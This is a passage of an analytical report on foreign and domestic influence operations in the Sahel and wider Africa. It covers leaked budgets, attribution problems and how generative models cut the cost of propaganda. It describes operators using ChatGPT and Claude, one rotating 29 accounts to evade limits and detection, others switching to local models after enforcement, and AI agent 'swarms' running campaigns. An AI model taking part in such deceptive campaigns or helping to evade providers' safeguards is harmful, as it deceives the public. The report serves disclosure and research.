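The files are also better evidence of what the Company did than of what it achieved, because staff have reason to make their work sound successful to their superiors. In September 2024 about 50 young people attended a youth conference in Bamako. The Russian House there paid the delegates' airfares, one of the Malian organisers confirmed. At the closing ceremony, several guests discovered that the organisers expected them to sign statements in favour of their countries joining the AES, and a Senegalese delegate refused. The Company's maps list the invitation of young Guineans among the year's results,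 but neither Guinea nor Senegal has joined.

### Influencers who use their own names

Some of the people who spread Russia's message are open about who they are. ISD's *Pro-Kremlin influencers target audiences in the Alliance of Sahel States* (2025) examines six of them. The best known are Nathalie Yamb, who is Swiss-Cameroonian, and Kemi Seba, who was born in France to Beninese parents. Each has more than two million followers. Of the other four, two live in Côte d'Ivoire, one in France and one in the United States. An influencer in Abidjan who addresses Malians is speaking from abroad, but from Côte d'Ivoire rather than Russia.

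The evidence about Russian funding varies from person to person. In 2022 the US State Department linked Yamb to organisations in Prigozhin's network, and the EU sanctioned her in June 2025. French authorities have accused Seba of taking Russian funds. He is also a special adviser to Niger's government and travels on a Nigerien diplomatic passport, so he may be speaking for Niger as much as for Russia. ISD did not name the four smaller influencers. It chose all six for their pro-Kremlin views, so its study can describe what they tell their audiences but can't show that Russia directs them. If these influencers are deceiving their audiences, they are hiding payments rather than their identities, and Meta's rule against fake accounts does not cover that.

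### Governments as operators

The governments of the Alliance of Sahel States (AES) also sponsor disinformation. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Mapping a Surge of Disinformation in Africa* (2024) ranks the juntas of Mali and Burkina Faso as West Africa's second-largest sponsor of disinformation, after Russia.

Burkina Faso's best-documented group is the BIR-C, short for a "rapid intervention battalion" for communication. It presents itself as a spontaneous citizens' movement, but an investigation published on 23 July 2026 by the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) described an organised mixture of activists, anonymous accounts and public officials. *Désinformation au Burkina* (Kouadio, 2026) reports that RSF obtained messages from a WhatsApp group called "Aigle" ("Eagle") and identified one participant's number as that of the defence minister, Célestin Simporé.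 That participant asked the others to make people believe that a phone number belonging to the Ivorian defence minister had been found on a terrorist after an attack.

If the messages are authentic and the number is his, they are about as direct as evidence of sponsorship can be. The government has not denied it. RFI's *Accusé d'avoir mis en place une «milice numérique» contre la presse* reports that the communication minister publicly paid tribute to the BIR-C on 3 August. The tribute confirms that the group has official approval, but not that Simporé ordered the rumour.

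The BIR-C, a Burkinabè group, is a domestic or foreign operator depending on its target. Its members first went after journalists at home, including Guezouma Sanogo, whom the authorities later arrested and forcibly sent to the front line. When it invents a story about a minister in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, it is a foreign operator. The junta's interests also can't always be separated from Russia's. RSF's *Smear campaign targets three journalists in Burkina Faso and two French journalists* describes attacks by bogus news sites affiliated with a "Pan-African Group for Trade and Investment". The attacks suited the junta, which had just expelled the two French reporters, but the Africa Center describes the Pan-African Group as a front that Russian embassies appear to have helped set up.

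### When nobody can name the sponsor

Since late 2025 a network built around two accounts, Scoop Africa and La Dépêche africaine, has been attacking the AES juntas and Russia's presence in the Sahel. Findings from an investigation by RFI and France 24 journalists appear in allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States*. At 1:04 a.m. on 1 March 2026, Scoop Africa posted an AI-generated clip in which a newsreader on Burkina Faso's state television announced that Traoré was sending two infantry battalions to Tehran. La Dépêche africaine shared it four minutes later. That account has only 10,000 followers on X, but one of its posts there passed 500,000 views. Scoop Africa's X account was earlier named Nikolai Piotr Melnikov, supposedly a Russian political scientist, when it published a fake notice from the Russian outlet Sputnik telling Russians to leave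 Mali.

The investigators connected about ten accounts by looking at which ones followed, liked and shared each other. Facebook's location data placed most of the network's pages in Côte d'Ivoire. A regional expert who asked for anonymity thought that some people there had decided to answer pro-AES disinformation "with the same weapons", but saw "no way to attribute it with certainty". The evidence therefore supports saying that the pages are mostly run from Côte d'Ivoire, but not attributing them to the Ivorian government or France. Douamba's network, which had the opposite politics, also ran pages from Côte d'Ivoire.

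Motive doesn't help much either. Embarrassing the juntas would benefit Ivorian and Beninese politicians whom pro-AES accounts have attacked, as well as France, Ukraine and the juntas' exiled opponents. The juntas may benefit too. Philip Brant, a researcher on jihadism in West Africa, told RFI that if accounts keep inventing massacres, people will not believe reports of real ones.

Videos praising Ibrahim Traoré raise the same difficulty from the other side. Olaigbe, a journalist, argues in *The cyber-fueled cult of Ibrahim Traoré* (2026) that Traoré has used AI, especially deepfakes, to build a cult of personality that hides his record. *The Propaganda Machines Selling Burkina Faso as Africa’s Economic Miracle*, an investigation by the Nigerian disinformation research centre DAIDAC, found identical or near-identical scripts on dozens of YouTube channels. One channel, opened in May 2025, drew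 71.5 million views from 133 videos in less than a year, or about 540,000 per video.

DAIDAC regards the channels as a coordinated system, and the Burkinabè government clearly has people who do this sort of work. But videos with this many views can also earn money without a sponsor. YouTube shares advertising income with qualifying channels, and at an assumed 50 cents per thousand views, 71.5 million views would bring in about $36,000. Anyone who noticed that such a video had done well could copy its script. The money would then come from advertisers who may never have heard of Traoré, and the channel owner might not care about Burkina Faso. Nobody has shown how many of the channels work this way.

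### What matching messages can prove

Similar messages are the easiest evidence of a foreign operation to find, but they are weak evidence on their own because people who share an opinion can post similar messages independently. ISD cites a 2024 survey in which nine in ten Malians were satisfied with their state's cooperation with Russia. Some respondents may have been wary of criticising a military government's ally, but even after a generous allowance for that, many Malians would praise Russia online without being paid.

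Matching times can mislead in the same way. In *Mapping Digital Influence, Political Legitimacy, and Geopolitical Realignment in West Africa*, Iruke, Ahmed and colleagues collected 30,558 posts and articles from July to September 2025 and concluded that the pro-junta, anti-Western narratives in them did not represent "organic discontent". Posts about the Alliance of Sahel States (AES) rose sharply in September, after its members announced their withdrawal from the International Criminal Court, but one would expect people to discuss such big news. The researchers concede that the timing may reflect ordinary public reaction. They also had no access to WhatsApp, the most widely used platform across the Sahel.

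Exact copying is better evidence of coordination than a shared theme. Nine pages that publish the same text within half an hour, as Douamba's did, are almost certainly working together, but the copying doesn't show who paid them. Generative models weaken this clue, but they don't hide bank transfers or leaked budgets, so such documents are especially important for establishing who paid.

| Case | Who wrote it | Who paid | Who benefits | Who was deceived |
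|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douamba's network | People mostly in the Central African Republic and Côte d'Ivoire | Unknown: perhaps Touadéra's government, Russia or other clients | Touadéra and Russia | Readers who took one group for many NGOs and newspapers |
| Saint Petersburg accounts, 2022 | African journalists, if the approach had worked | Unknown, but with links to former Internet Research Agency activity | Presumably Russia | The journalists and their readers |
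| The Company's articles | Local journalists | The Company | Russia and the AES juntas | Readers, and some of the journalists |
| Pro-Kremlin influencers | The influencers | Mostly unknown; French authorities allege Russian money in Seba's case | Russia, the juntas and the influencers | Perhaps viewers, about money |
| BIR-C | Activists, anonymous accounts and officials | No public record of payments, but open government support | Burkina Faso's junta | Readers who believe its rumours or take it for a spontaneous movement |
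| Scoop Africa network | Unknown people, mostly in Côte d'Ivoire | Unknown | The juntas' opponents, and possibly the juntas | Viewers who took the fakes for real broadcasts |
| Traoré videos | Owners of dozens of channels | Unknown; advertisers in some cases | Traoré and the channel owners | Viewers who believe the inventions |

### Counting campaigns by sponsor

The count that journalists and officials quote most often comes from the Africa Center, an academic institution within the US Defense Department. In March 2024 it counted 189 disinformation campaigns in Africa. It attributed 80 of them, or 42%, to Russia, and nearly 60% to foreign states overall, chiefly Russia, China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. West Africa had 72 campaigns, about half of them linked to Russia. Central Africa had 21, and the Center links Russia to eight campaigns in the Central African Republic.

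The Center compiles cases that others have already exposed, so its count depends on who is looking and for what. Its first list, *Documented Disinformation Campaigns in Africa* (2022), gives each campaign's sponsor, aims and tactics, with links to published reports. The 2024 edition drew on more than 30 African research, media and fact-checking organisations, according to the podcast *Disinformation campaigns on the African continent*. *The disinformation landscape in West Africa and beyond* (2023), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reports that the April 2022 edition had 23 campaigns, nine of which DFRLab had found. The Center says that the total had nearly quadrupled since 2022, to 189, which implies a starting point of about 50 rather than 23. Whichever baseline is used, part of the rise must come from more people searching. The Center also says that 189 is surely an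 undercount.

The missing cases are probably more often domestic than the recorded ones, because platforms and Western-funded researchers have spent years learning to recognise Russian networks, while a governor's hired WhatsApp groups are much harder to see from outside. If so, the true foreign share is lower than 60%. The Center also counts only disinformation, so it could leave out an operation that relied on true stories and fake identities.

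A campaign is also an awkward unit, since three accounts in Saint Petersburg and a network of 122 pages could each count as one. An earlier breakdown in Duerksen's *Mapping Disinformation in Africa*, a set of slides from the Center, attributed 14 campaigns to domestic political or economic actors and only one to China, but China's campaign targeted at least 27 countries. China is far behind domestic actors by number of campaigns but could well be ahead by number of countries targeted.

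Like Facebook's label, the sponsor categories are hard to apply to mixed cases. The Center lists Kremlin-linked actors, domestic politicians and military governments, among others, under separate headings. Yet it observes that Russian-connected disinformation in the Central African Republic blurs the line between external and domestic, because Russia has built up a corps of local journalists, bloggers and spokesmen who promote Touadéra. If Russia paid for an article by a journalist in Bangui and the president welcomed it, the article would fit under two of those headings.

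## What an operation costs, and which costs generative models reduce

The budget of an influence operation has roughly six parts: staff and planning, writing and translation, images and video, accounts and their replacement, paid placement and advertising, and local agents and events. Generative models make some of these much cheaper and hardly affect others, so a sponsor's saving depends on how it divides its money. The Company's leaked files are useful because they contain prices as well as plans, but they mostly cover January to October 2024 and come from a contractor that had reasons to exaggerate.

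### The Company's budget

The Company budgeted almost 660 million roubles over those ten months. Newsrooms that worked from the same files have published different dollar totals. *A new chef in the kitchen* (2026), by INPACT, the organisation behind All Eyes on Wagner, gives $7.2 million. Peruchon and Layan's *Propaganda Machine* (2026) gives nearly $7.3 million, although its list of key findings has the same number in euros. *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026), by the Russian investigative outlet IStories, gives $8.6 million. Exchange rates almost certainly explain the difference. The lower totals imply about 91 roubles to the dollar, close to the 2024 rate, and the highest implies about 77, close to the rate when the articles appeared. The lower totals are better for money spent in 2024, and they average about $730,000 a month. The monthly amounts varied, though, and All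 Eyes on Wagner found that the network took in more than 90 million roubles in cash, or about $1 million, in July 2024 alone.

Paid placement is the largest expense that journalists have been able to price. Peruchon and Layan found that the Company often spent more than $300,000 a month on getting articles published. In August 2024 it set aside $340,000 for the placements of one anti-Western project, code-named Magadan. That would have been 47% of an average month's budget, or about a third if August was as expensive as July. INPACT gives the same sum for 516 articles, posts and videos across Africa and Latin America that month, or $659 each. By comparison, the Russian-linked network that Facebook removed from the Central African Republic in 2020 had spent about $38,000 on advertisements in total.

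Prices varied widely by country. The Company paid up to $600 for an article in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya. *Russia listed Ivory Coast as a promising country for influence operations* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, describes nearly 650 articles in 35 French-language West African outlets between June and October 2024, at $250 to $700 each.

The costs of the other five parts are harder to estimate. The table lists what INPACT, All Eyes on Wagner, IStories, and Peruchon and Layan found in the files, and what a generative model could plausibly take over.

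| Part of the budget | What the files show | What a model could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and planning | 98 people by May 2024, among them analysts who monitored 15 countries; an office in Saint Petersburg at about 148,000 roubles a month (under $2,000); opinion polls, one of them with 1,133 respondents in the Democratic Republic of Congo | Press summaries, background research, drafts of plans |
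| Writing and translation | A translation desk, but no total | Most first drafts, at least in widely used languages |
| Images and video | Counted together with articles, without a separate price | Most illustrations and short clips |
| Accounts and their replacement | Facebook accounts that a manager ordered under African names; no prices | The persona's picture and life story, but not an account that the platform accepts |
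| Paid placement and advertising | Often more than $300,000 a month for articles; payments to Telegram channels | Nothing directly |
| Local agents and events | About $57,000 for a rally in Bangui and several similar events; nearly $100,000 for the Central African Republic in May 2024, partly for the radio station Lengo Sengo; paid demonstrations, graffiti artists and merchandise | Slogans and invitations |

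The Bangui rally shows why the last row is hard to automate. In February 2024, a convoy of fifty motorcyclists rode through the city to the US embassy with signs supporting Donald Trump. A language model could have written the signs, but the Company would still have needed the riders. The $57,000 also paid for a round table on American activity in the country, an anti-American flash mob, and newspaper coverage of the rally.

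### What the files leave out

The published figures do not list wages, writing or translation separately, but one journalist's pay gives a rough idea of the share spent on content. Ephrem Yalike, the Central African reporter who later exposed his Russian employers, earned about $50 an article, and three articles brought in more than his usual monthly salary. If the Company had paid that rate for all 516 items in August 2024, writing them would have cost about $26,000, or 3.5% of an average month's budget. This is probably too low, because an Argentine writer would have cost more and the Company's own staff also wrote, edited and translated. But it suggests that the Company spent far more on placing articles in newspapers than on writing them.

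The prices may be inflated. FDD's *How Russia Used Influence Operations To Undermine U.S. Interests in Africa* (2026), from a Washington think tank, says the Company probably had an incentive to exaggerate its impact to win more money from the SVR. A contractor that exaggerates its results could also pad its costs. The Chadian journalists who admitted to running sponsored reports for the Company's men said they were paid about €75 to €300, below the $250 to $700 in the West African tables. Rates may be lower in Chad, or the difference could have gone to editors, middlemen or the Company's own people. Pulse Live Kenya, one of the outlets in the files, told INPACT that such posts often reach it through public relations agencies, which presumably take a share, and that it had labelled them as paid content.

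Official accounts don't help verify any of this. JSC Inter, the small Saint Petersburg firm through which the SVR passed money to the network, reported a turnover of 6.7 million roubles for 2024, according to All Eyes on Wagner. That is about a hundredth of the Company's ten-month budget. Most of the money seems to have moved in cash.

The budget also covers only the Company. African Initiative, the Russian state broadcasters and Africa Corps have their own funding, so $7.3 million is only part of the cost of Russian influence in Africa.

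### The price of a machine-written message

Researchers tried to estimate the savings from language models before there was much evidence that operators were using them. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues forecast in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) that cheaper propaganda would draw in more actors and give an advantage to propagandists for hire who automated their writing. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Musser, a co-author of the earlier paper, modelled the cost of producing content at scale. Musser found that a language model would save money even if only about a quarter of its drafts were usable, and that a highly reliable model could cut content costs by up to 70%.

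An example shows why the threshold is so low. Suppose a person needs four minutes to write a post and one minute to check a draft. An operator who discards three of every four drafts spends four minutes checking for each usable post and breaks even, and discarding fewer saves time. The models of 2023 are out of date, so Musser's numbers are now mainly of historical interest. But the cost can't fall to zero as long as somebody reads the drafts.

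Later experiments have tested how well cheap models do the writing. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) used four small models that run on ordinary consumer hardware. Each model wrote as eight personas, which ranged from far left to far right and differed in tone, in 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In each discussion, each persona replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. The models refused none of the requests and produced 11,520 replies.

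One of the four models, Qwen3-30B, then graded all the replies, including its own. Its median scores for how well the replies matched their personas were 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, and the choice of persona affected the scores more than the choice of model. When the personas had to argue against a comment, the share of replies from far-left and far-right personas that the grader marked as extreme rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%.

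Olejnik's experiment tested whether the models could stay in character but not whether they could change anyone's mind. No human read the replies for quality, and a model that grades its own replies might favour them, although in this case its own replies had the lowest persona scores. All the replies were in English. They often missed the requested length of about 300 characters, and only 3% to 25% of direct replies to a post came within a fifth of it.

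The study also doesn't give a price per message, but we can make a rough estimate. A reply of 300 characters is about 75 of the word pieces that a language model produces. At an assumed 30 pieces a second, one computer would write all 11,520 replies in eight hours, using perhaps a dollar's worth of electricity. A person who took five minutes over each reply would need 960 hours, or 24 working weeks. If someone spent a minute checking each machine-written reply, the checking would take 192 hours, making the work five times cheaper instead of thousands of times cheaper. An operator can skip the checking, but then mistakes will be published under the persona's name.

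Schroeder, Olejnik and colleagues conclude from such experiments that small open-weight models can make short political messages faster and cheaper to produce, but they add that nobody has tested the models in coordinated real-world campaigns.

The Company's own AI bills are tiny. INPACT's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reproduces two invoices from April and May 2026 for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, each a little over €20 a month. INPACT traced them to Artur Tevosyan, the Company's coordinator in the Central African Republic. OpenAI suspended a group of accounts it connected to the subscriptions, which had been used mainly to translate and summarise press reviews about the country and do open-source research. Together, the two subscriptions cost about one two-thousandth of what the Company had budgeted for the Central African Republic in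 May 2024. Harouna Drabo, a journalist and expert on information warfare, told INPACT that generative AI significantly reduces the human, technical and logistical costs of Russian operations. Savings on the human costs of translation are easy to believe, but there is little sign yet of savings on logistics.

Secrecy adds costs beyond the subscription price. INPACT's *Breached* (2026) draws on a second, larger leak, which includes the Company's internal memos from the months after the first files became public. The Company's security staff now treat AI tools as a possible source of leaks. Only some employees may use the tools, and they must remove identifying details from anything they enter. The Company has also decided to run models on its own hardware instead of in the cloud, though it acknowledges in the memos that this brings new risks, such as malware and configuration errors. The memos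 date from March and May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still billing Tevosyan in April and May, so either the rules took effect late or they allowed exceptions.

Musser predicted in 2023 that monitoring by AI companies would cost propagandists little once they could switch to open models. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) offers some support. Anthropic has seen actors move to open-source models after its enforcement became too much trouble, and Mali's government ended up running a surveillance platform locally with other models. But a network that runs its own models has to maintain them and may have to accept weaker ones. This is probably more a nuisance than a deterrent to an organisation that spends $730,000 a month.

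### From a message to a campaign

Writing a cheap message is only the first step of a campaign, and an operator also has to pay for several of the steps that follow. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network with up to 100,000 AI agents, in which a post can influence a simulated user only after the platform has shown it to that user and the user has come across it. The simulation can't show how real people would react, but it does show how many steps lie between writing a post and influencing someone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes threat actors who combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

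A short formula shows how much the other costs matter. Let *s* be the share of the budget that goes on content, and let a model make content *k* times cheaper. Content then costs *s*/*k* of the old budget instead of *s*, while the rest stays the same, so the total falls by

*s*(1 − 1/*k*).

If content takes a fifth of the budget (*s* = 0.2) and a model makes it ten times cheaper (*k* = 10), the operation saves 0.2 × 0.9, or 18% of its budget. If content takes 70% of the budget, the same model saves 63%. Both shares are assumptions, because the leaked files contain no figure for content. The table also shows the savings when *k* is about 3.3, which corresponds to Musser's best case of a 70% cut, and when content is free.

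| Share of the budget spent on content | Content 3.3 times cheaper | Content 10 times cheaper | Content free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| 70% | 49% | 63% | 70% |

The share of its budget that an operation spends on content affects its savings much more than the quality of the model does. An operation that spends a fifth of its budget on content can never save more than a fifth, however good the model becomes, while one that spends 70% saves almost half even with Musser's less favorable value of *k*.

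The leaks narrow the range for the Company. In a month when it spent $300,000 on placement, out of an average monthly budget of $730,000, at most 59% remained for everything else, including analysts, polls, flights, events and rent. So 70% is impossible. A fifth is plausible, and may be too high if Yalike's pay was typical.

However, a good objection to applying the formula only to content is that models now also do some of the planning and management. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence operators who used Claude to produce manuals, databases of targets and employment contracts, work that would otherwise have needed a staffed office. One operator in Bangui used it to draft job descriptions and score employees' articles.

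The formula extends to other parts of the budget, because the savings add up. Suppose that, besides the fifth spent on content, another 30% goes on staff and planning, and that models halve that cost. This saves another 15% of the budget, raising the total saving from 18% to 33%. These shares are assumptions too, but a model that can do office work probably saves a large organisation more than one that can only write posts.

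### Rich sponsors and poor ones

On these numbers, a sponsor like the Company saves relatively little. An 18% saving on $7.3 million is about $1.3 million over ten months, which would matter to a newspaper in Bangui but not much to a Russian intelligence service. There is also no sign that the Company has shrunk, and INPACT found that it has since extended its work to Europe, the Middle East and India.

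But a sponsor can spend the savings on more placements. At the average price in August 2024, $1.3 million would buy about 200 more a month, on top of the 516 the Company paid for in August. Cheaper writing would then lead to more distribution, even though the model distributes nothing itself. Whether the Company has done this is unknown, because detailed budgets for the years it used AI are not public.

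Cheap text may also replace some of the payments to newspapers. According to Euromaidan Press, some West African outlets received free, ready-written articles through intermediaries, while others took money. An Ivorian journalist who published 18 of the Company's articles said he did not know they came from a Russian intelligence operation. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina*, based on research with the African organisation Code for Africa, describes a similar route into the press and identifies 44 Russian-linked ghost reporters and fake experts who have appeared in African news outlets since 2021.

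An editor with few reporters and no budget values a finished article, so an operator can offer copy in place of cash. This practice predates ChatGPT, but models make the copy cheaper to produce. If the Company had supplied free articles instead of paying for one in four of its August placements, it would have saved about $85,000 that month. The formula omits this saving because it treats writing and placement as separate costs.

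The argument is different for an actor with almost no money, who may spend the whole budget on content. Someone with $1,000 a month who pays writers $50 an article can afford 20 articles and nothing else. If a model cuts the cost to $5 an article, the same 20 cost $100, which saves 90% of the budget. The remaining $900 buys three placements at $250 each, the lower end of the West African prices.

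Anthropic found one such operator, a single person in rural Bangladesh who had used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, a party driven from power in 2024. The operator had written a program to request the material in batches and rotated through 29 accounts to avoid limits and detection. Ten years ago this would have needed a small newsroom. The case gives some support to Goldstein and colleagues' forecast that cheaper propaganda would attract more actors, but a handful of cases that one company happened to catch can't show how many people have started for this reason. Small operators such as Harouna Douamba were already running networks of fake news pages in French-speaking Africa before language models became widely available.

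Actors with little money also find that the remaining costs, such as reaching an audience, are the hard ones to meet. Anthropic saw videos that matched the Bangladeshi operator's output on several channels, but no evidence that they reached a wider audience. A French advertising agency with more resources did little better. Its network used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. At Yalike's rate of $50 each, the articles would have cost about $446,000 to write. The agency avoided most of that expense, but it still had to find readers.

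## What operators have produced with generative models

Since 2023, operators have used generative models to write French news scripts for African audiences, produce articles for an invented scholar and fake Malian battles on TikTok. In each case people still did much of the work, from choosing the message to running the accounts. Schroeder and colleagues rank operations on four levels by how much of that work people still do.

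### Four levels of automation

The lowest level is AI-assisted content production, in which people use a model to create, translate, summarise or vary political messages and do the rest themselves. Above it are coordinated synthetic personas, which are accounts with different identities that spread aligned content while people largely direct them. The next level is an adaptive multi-agent campaign, in which the accounts are run by AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for a new instruction each time. The agents respond to likes and replies, change their messages or targets, and coordinate with one another under less supervision. At the top are goal-revising swarms, whose agents also change the campaign's intermediate aims and share out the tasks. Schroeder and colleagues treat this level as speculative.

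They use the word "swarm" only for systems that combine multiple agents, a common objective, lasting identities or memories, adaptation to events, and some ability to reassign tasks or revise tactics as a group. Each property is a matter of degree, and volume is not one of them. A thousand accounts that repost the same slogans on a schedule are not a swarm, and neither are forty accounts whose owner writes their posts with ChatGPT.

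The ladder measures only independence from human operators. Someone who translates articles for a popular page can reach far more people than a network of agents that nobody follows. The ladder is also hard to apply from outside, because readers see an account's posts but not who or what decided to publish them. The synthetic persona label is useful only where a model supplies a good part of a persona's words, face or voice. Its wording would almost fit the rival networks of 2020, which ran coordinated false identities and in two cases probably gave them AI-generated faces, but people wrote what those personas said.

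### Presenters for Burkina Faso's junta

In January 2023, four months after Ibrahim Traoré seized power in Burkina Faso, a video appeared of a woman called Alisha, a self-described pan-Africanist, urging people to support the new authorities. In a second video, several other speakers delivered the same script. None of the speakers in either video was a real person. According to ADF's *Concern grows as deepfakes spread misinformation* (2023), they stood stiffly, their lips did not match their words, and they mispronounced "Burkina Faso".

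*Someone Made AI Videos of 'Americans' Backing a Military Coup* (VICE, 2023) confirmed that the videos were made with Synthesia, a company whose software turns a typed script into a video of an artificial presenter reading it. Synthesia banned the customer but refused to name them. Some Twitter users blamed the Wagner Group, but VICE noted that they had no evidence. The sponsor could equally have been Russian, an official in Ouagadougou, or a private supporter of the coup. The headline's description of the presenters as "Americans" is also doubtful, since none of them claims to be American in the lines VICE quoted.

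The videos circulated on WhatsApp, which publishes no view counts, so nobody knows how many people saw them. Tracy Harwood, a professor of digital culture, told VICE she would be surprised if anyone fell for them. But Ibrahima Maiga, a Burkinabè commentator who supported the junta, posted one on Facebook. He told VICE he had found it on WhatsApp and did not know it was AI-generated, and he appears to have deleted it soon afterwards. If he was telling the truth, the poor quality did not stop a politically engaged viewer from passing it on.

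The script contained no abuse and no obvious falsehood, so Synthesia's moderators had little basis for judging it. The company's chief executive said that doing so required a deep understanding of the context. But Synthesia had used one of the same AI-generated presenters in a promotional video to say that moderation made spreading misinformation impossible.

This is AI-assisted content on the ladder. Somebody wrote one script and a model generated several faces to present it, but no one has found accounts that kept using the "Alisha" persona after her appearance.

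### Stop News and African Initiative

A Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News" used models much more regularly. OpenAI described it in October 2024 and banned a new set of accounts a year later, according to *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). The work looked like a marketing company's, since the same users also produced advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed online gambling. For their political work, they generated text for websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain, including Newstop Africa.

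The operators typically gave ChatGPT a long Russian text and asked for a short video script, then a French translation, and then a description and hashtags. Some of the finished scripts appeared on Newstop Africa's YouTube channel. Others went to separate YouTube and TikTok channels where an AI-generated newsreader praised Russia and criticised France and the United States. OpenAI's models do not seem to have produced the newsreader, and the company could not tell which service did. In one video praising Africa Corps, a caption had "ces" instead of "ses", although ChatGPT's translation had the right word. OpenAI's investigators concluded that someone had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it.

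The audience was small. In August 2025, Newstop Africa's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The newsreader did better, with about 1,900 followers on each channel. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, an average of about 5,100 each. Its 56 TikTok videos averaged 105 likes, and their views ranged from 87 to 63,300. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had cited the YouTube videos in the media or shared them elsewhere.

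In 2024 OpenAI placed the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because several British websites appeared to have "information partnerships" with it. Researchers, including those at VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws to add material to the sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two, which covers activity on several platforms without a significant breakout to real communities. Investigators can overrate an operation if they count the websites carrying its content without checking how the content got there.

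Judging by VIGINUM's own investigation, the client was probably African Initiative, a Moscow news agency. VIGINUM, the EU's diplomatic service and the British Foreign Office published a joint technical report on the agency on 12 June 2025, according to EEAS's *African initiative* (2025). African Initiative operates openly, but The Brussels Times' *French agency denounces Russian disinformation initiative in Africa* reports that VIGINUM also linked it to "clandestine digital activities". Some of the people who run it reportedly served in Wagner (Nilsson-Julien, *The African Initiative*, Euronews, 2025).

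African Initiative left much of the covert work to a web-marketing subcontractor. *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*, a news agency dispatch in Uganda's Bukedde, describes AI-generated text, images and video, and several thousand articles, most of them not political. The non-political articles presumably made the sites look like real news outlets. VIGINUM concluded that the Russian state, particularly its intelligence services, probably directs African Initiative's activities. It named the subcontractor's method "AI-Freak". Hervé Letoqueux, VIGINUM's head of operations, presented the investigation in a conference talk, *AI-Freak, an informational modus operandi*.

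Stop News and AI-Freak look like one operation. Both involved a Russian marketing contractor and fake news sites for African readers. OpenAI also cites VIGINUM's research on what happened to Stop News, including the finding that AI-generated images fell sharply after OpenAI and Meta exposed the operation. OpenAI saw users' prompts, while VIGINUM traced the websites to a sponsor. If the two are one operation, listing them as separate examples of Russian AI use in Africa counts the same contractor twice.

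### The scholar Manuel Godsin

The operators of Stop News tried to build their own news outlets, while a ChatGPT user in an operation OpenAI named "No Bell" placed articles in outlets that already had readers. OpenAI took the name from an article arguing that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the article was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team.

Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that began in August 2025 and posed as local news sources in Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages, which had about 30,000 followers and had spent around $7,000 on advertisements. The pages mostly promoted real articles, published elsewhere, that suited their message. They used AI for profile pictures, advertisements and some other material. Meta passed its findings to OpenAI, which found and banned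 a ChatGPT account used to write posts for some of the pages.

OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that the account's user probably worked in Russia. The user usually wrote in English, but sometimes pasted Russian instructions and corrections from a manager. Besides posts, the user produced long commentaries that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Some were about local matters, such as court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. The user also asked for text without the long dashes that readers associate with AI. On one Ghanaian site, somebody had deleted the dashes and left the sentences garbled.

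Many of the commentaries carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's research database. His photograph matched that of a law student from Saint Petersburg. The research organisation Code for Africa found that the University of Oslo, which had supposedly given Godsin a master's degree, had no record of him and did not offer the course (Vanguard, *AI 'expert' exposed*, 2026).

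OpenAI found Godsin's byline on 53 articles. Code for Africa confirmed 42 of them, which had appeared a total of 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight countries. Independent Media, one of South Africa's largest press groups, accounted for 45 of those 77 appearances. Vanguard, the Nigerian newspaper that printed the investigation, had also run Godsin's work and took it down after Code for Africa got in touch.

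The headlines overstate AI's role in creating Godsin. Code for Africa found Godsin articles from September 2024, almost a year before Meta's network began. OpenAI distinguishes between articles that its user generated and articles that merely carried Godsin's name, and nobody has established how many of the 53 ChatGPT wrote. Independent Media's titles had also published fake bylines before, carrying a fictitious journalist's articles 75 times by September 2022.

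OpenAI put No Bell at the low end of Category Four, for breakout to mainstream media. That rating is too high if the websites were paid to publish the articles. Thirteen of the 27 websites had already appeared in investigations of foreign influence. *The South African*, which had tagged its Godsin article as partner content, removed it and promised tighter control over "paid content".

One article does appear to have spread widely. In September 2025 *The Sunday Independent* published Godsin's claim that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa. The newspaper retracted the story eight days later, but by then a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers had repeated the claim. On Facebook, where the operators had to attract readers themselves, their largest page had about 3,000 followers.

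Code for Africa also noticed that several Godsin articles appeared within days of African Initiative items on the same subjects. Some of this overlap proves little, since any commentator might have written about, for example, the supposed expulsion of South Africa's ambassador from the United States in March 2025. An accusation against Bancroft, an American security company active in the Central African Republic, is more distinctive, but a freelance propagandist could also have taken it from African Initiative's website.

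### The four sides in Mali

On 9 September 2026 the Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar, published "Algorithms at War", a study of how each side in Mali's conflict uses generative AI. The newspaper Sud Quotidien (2026) gives the fullest account of its findings.

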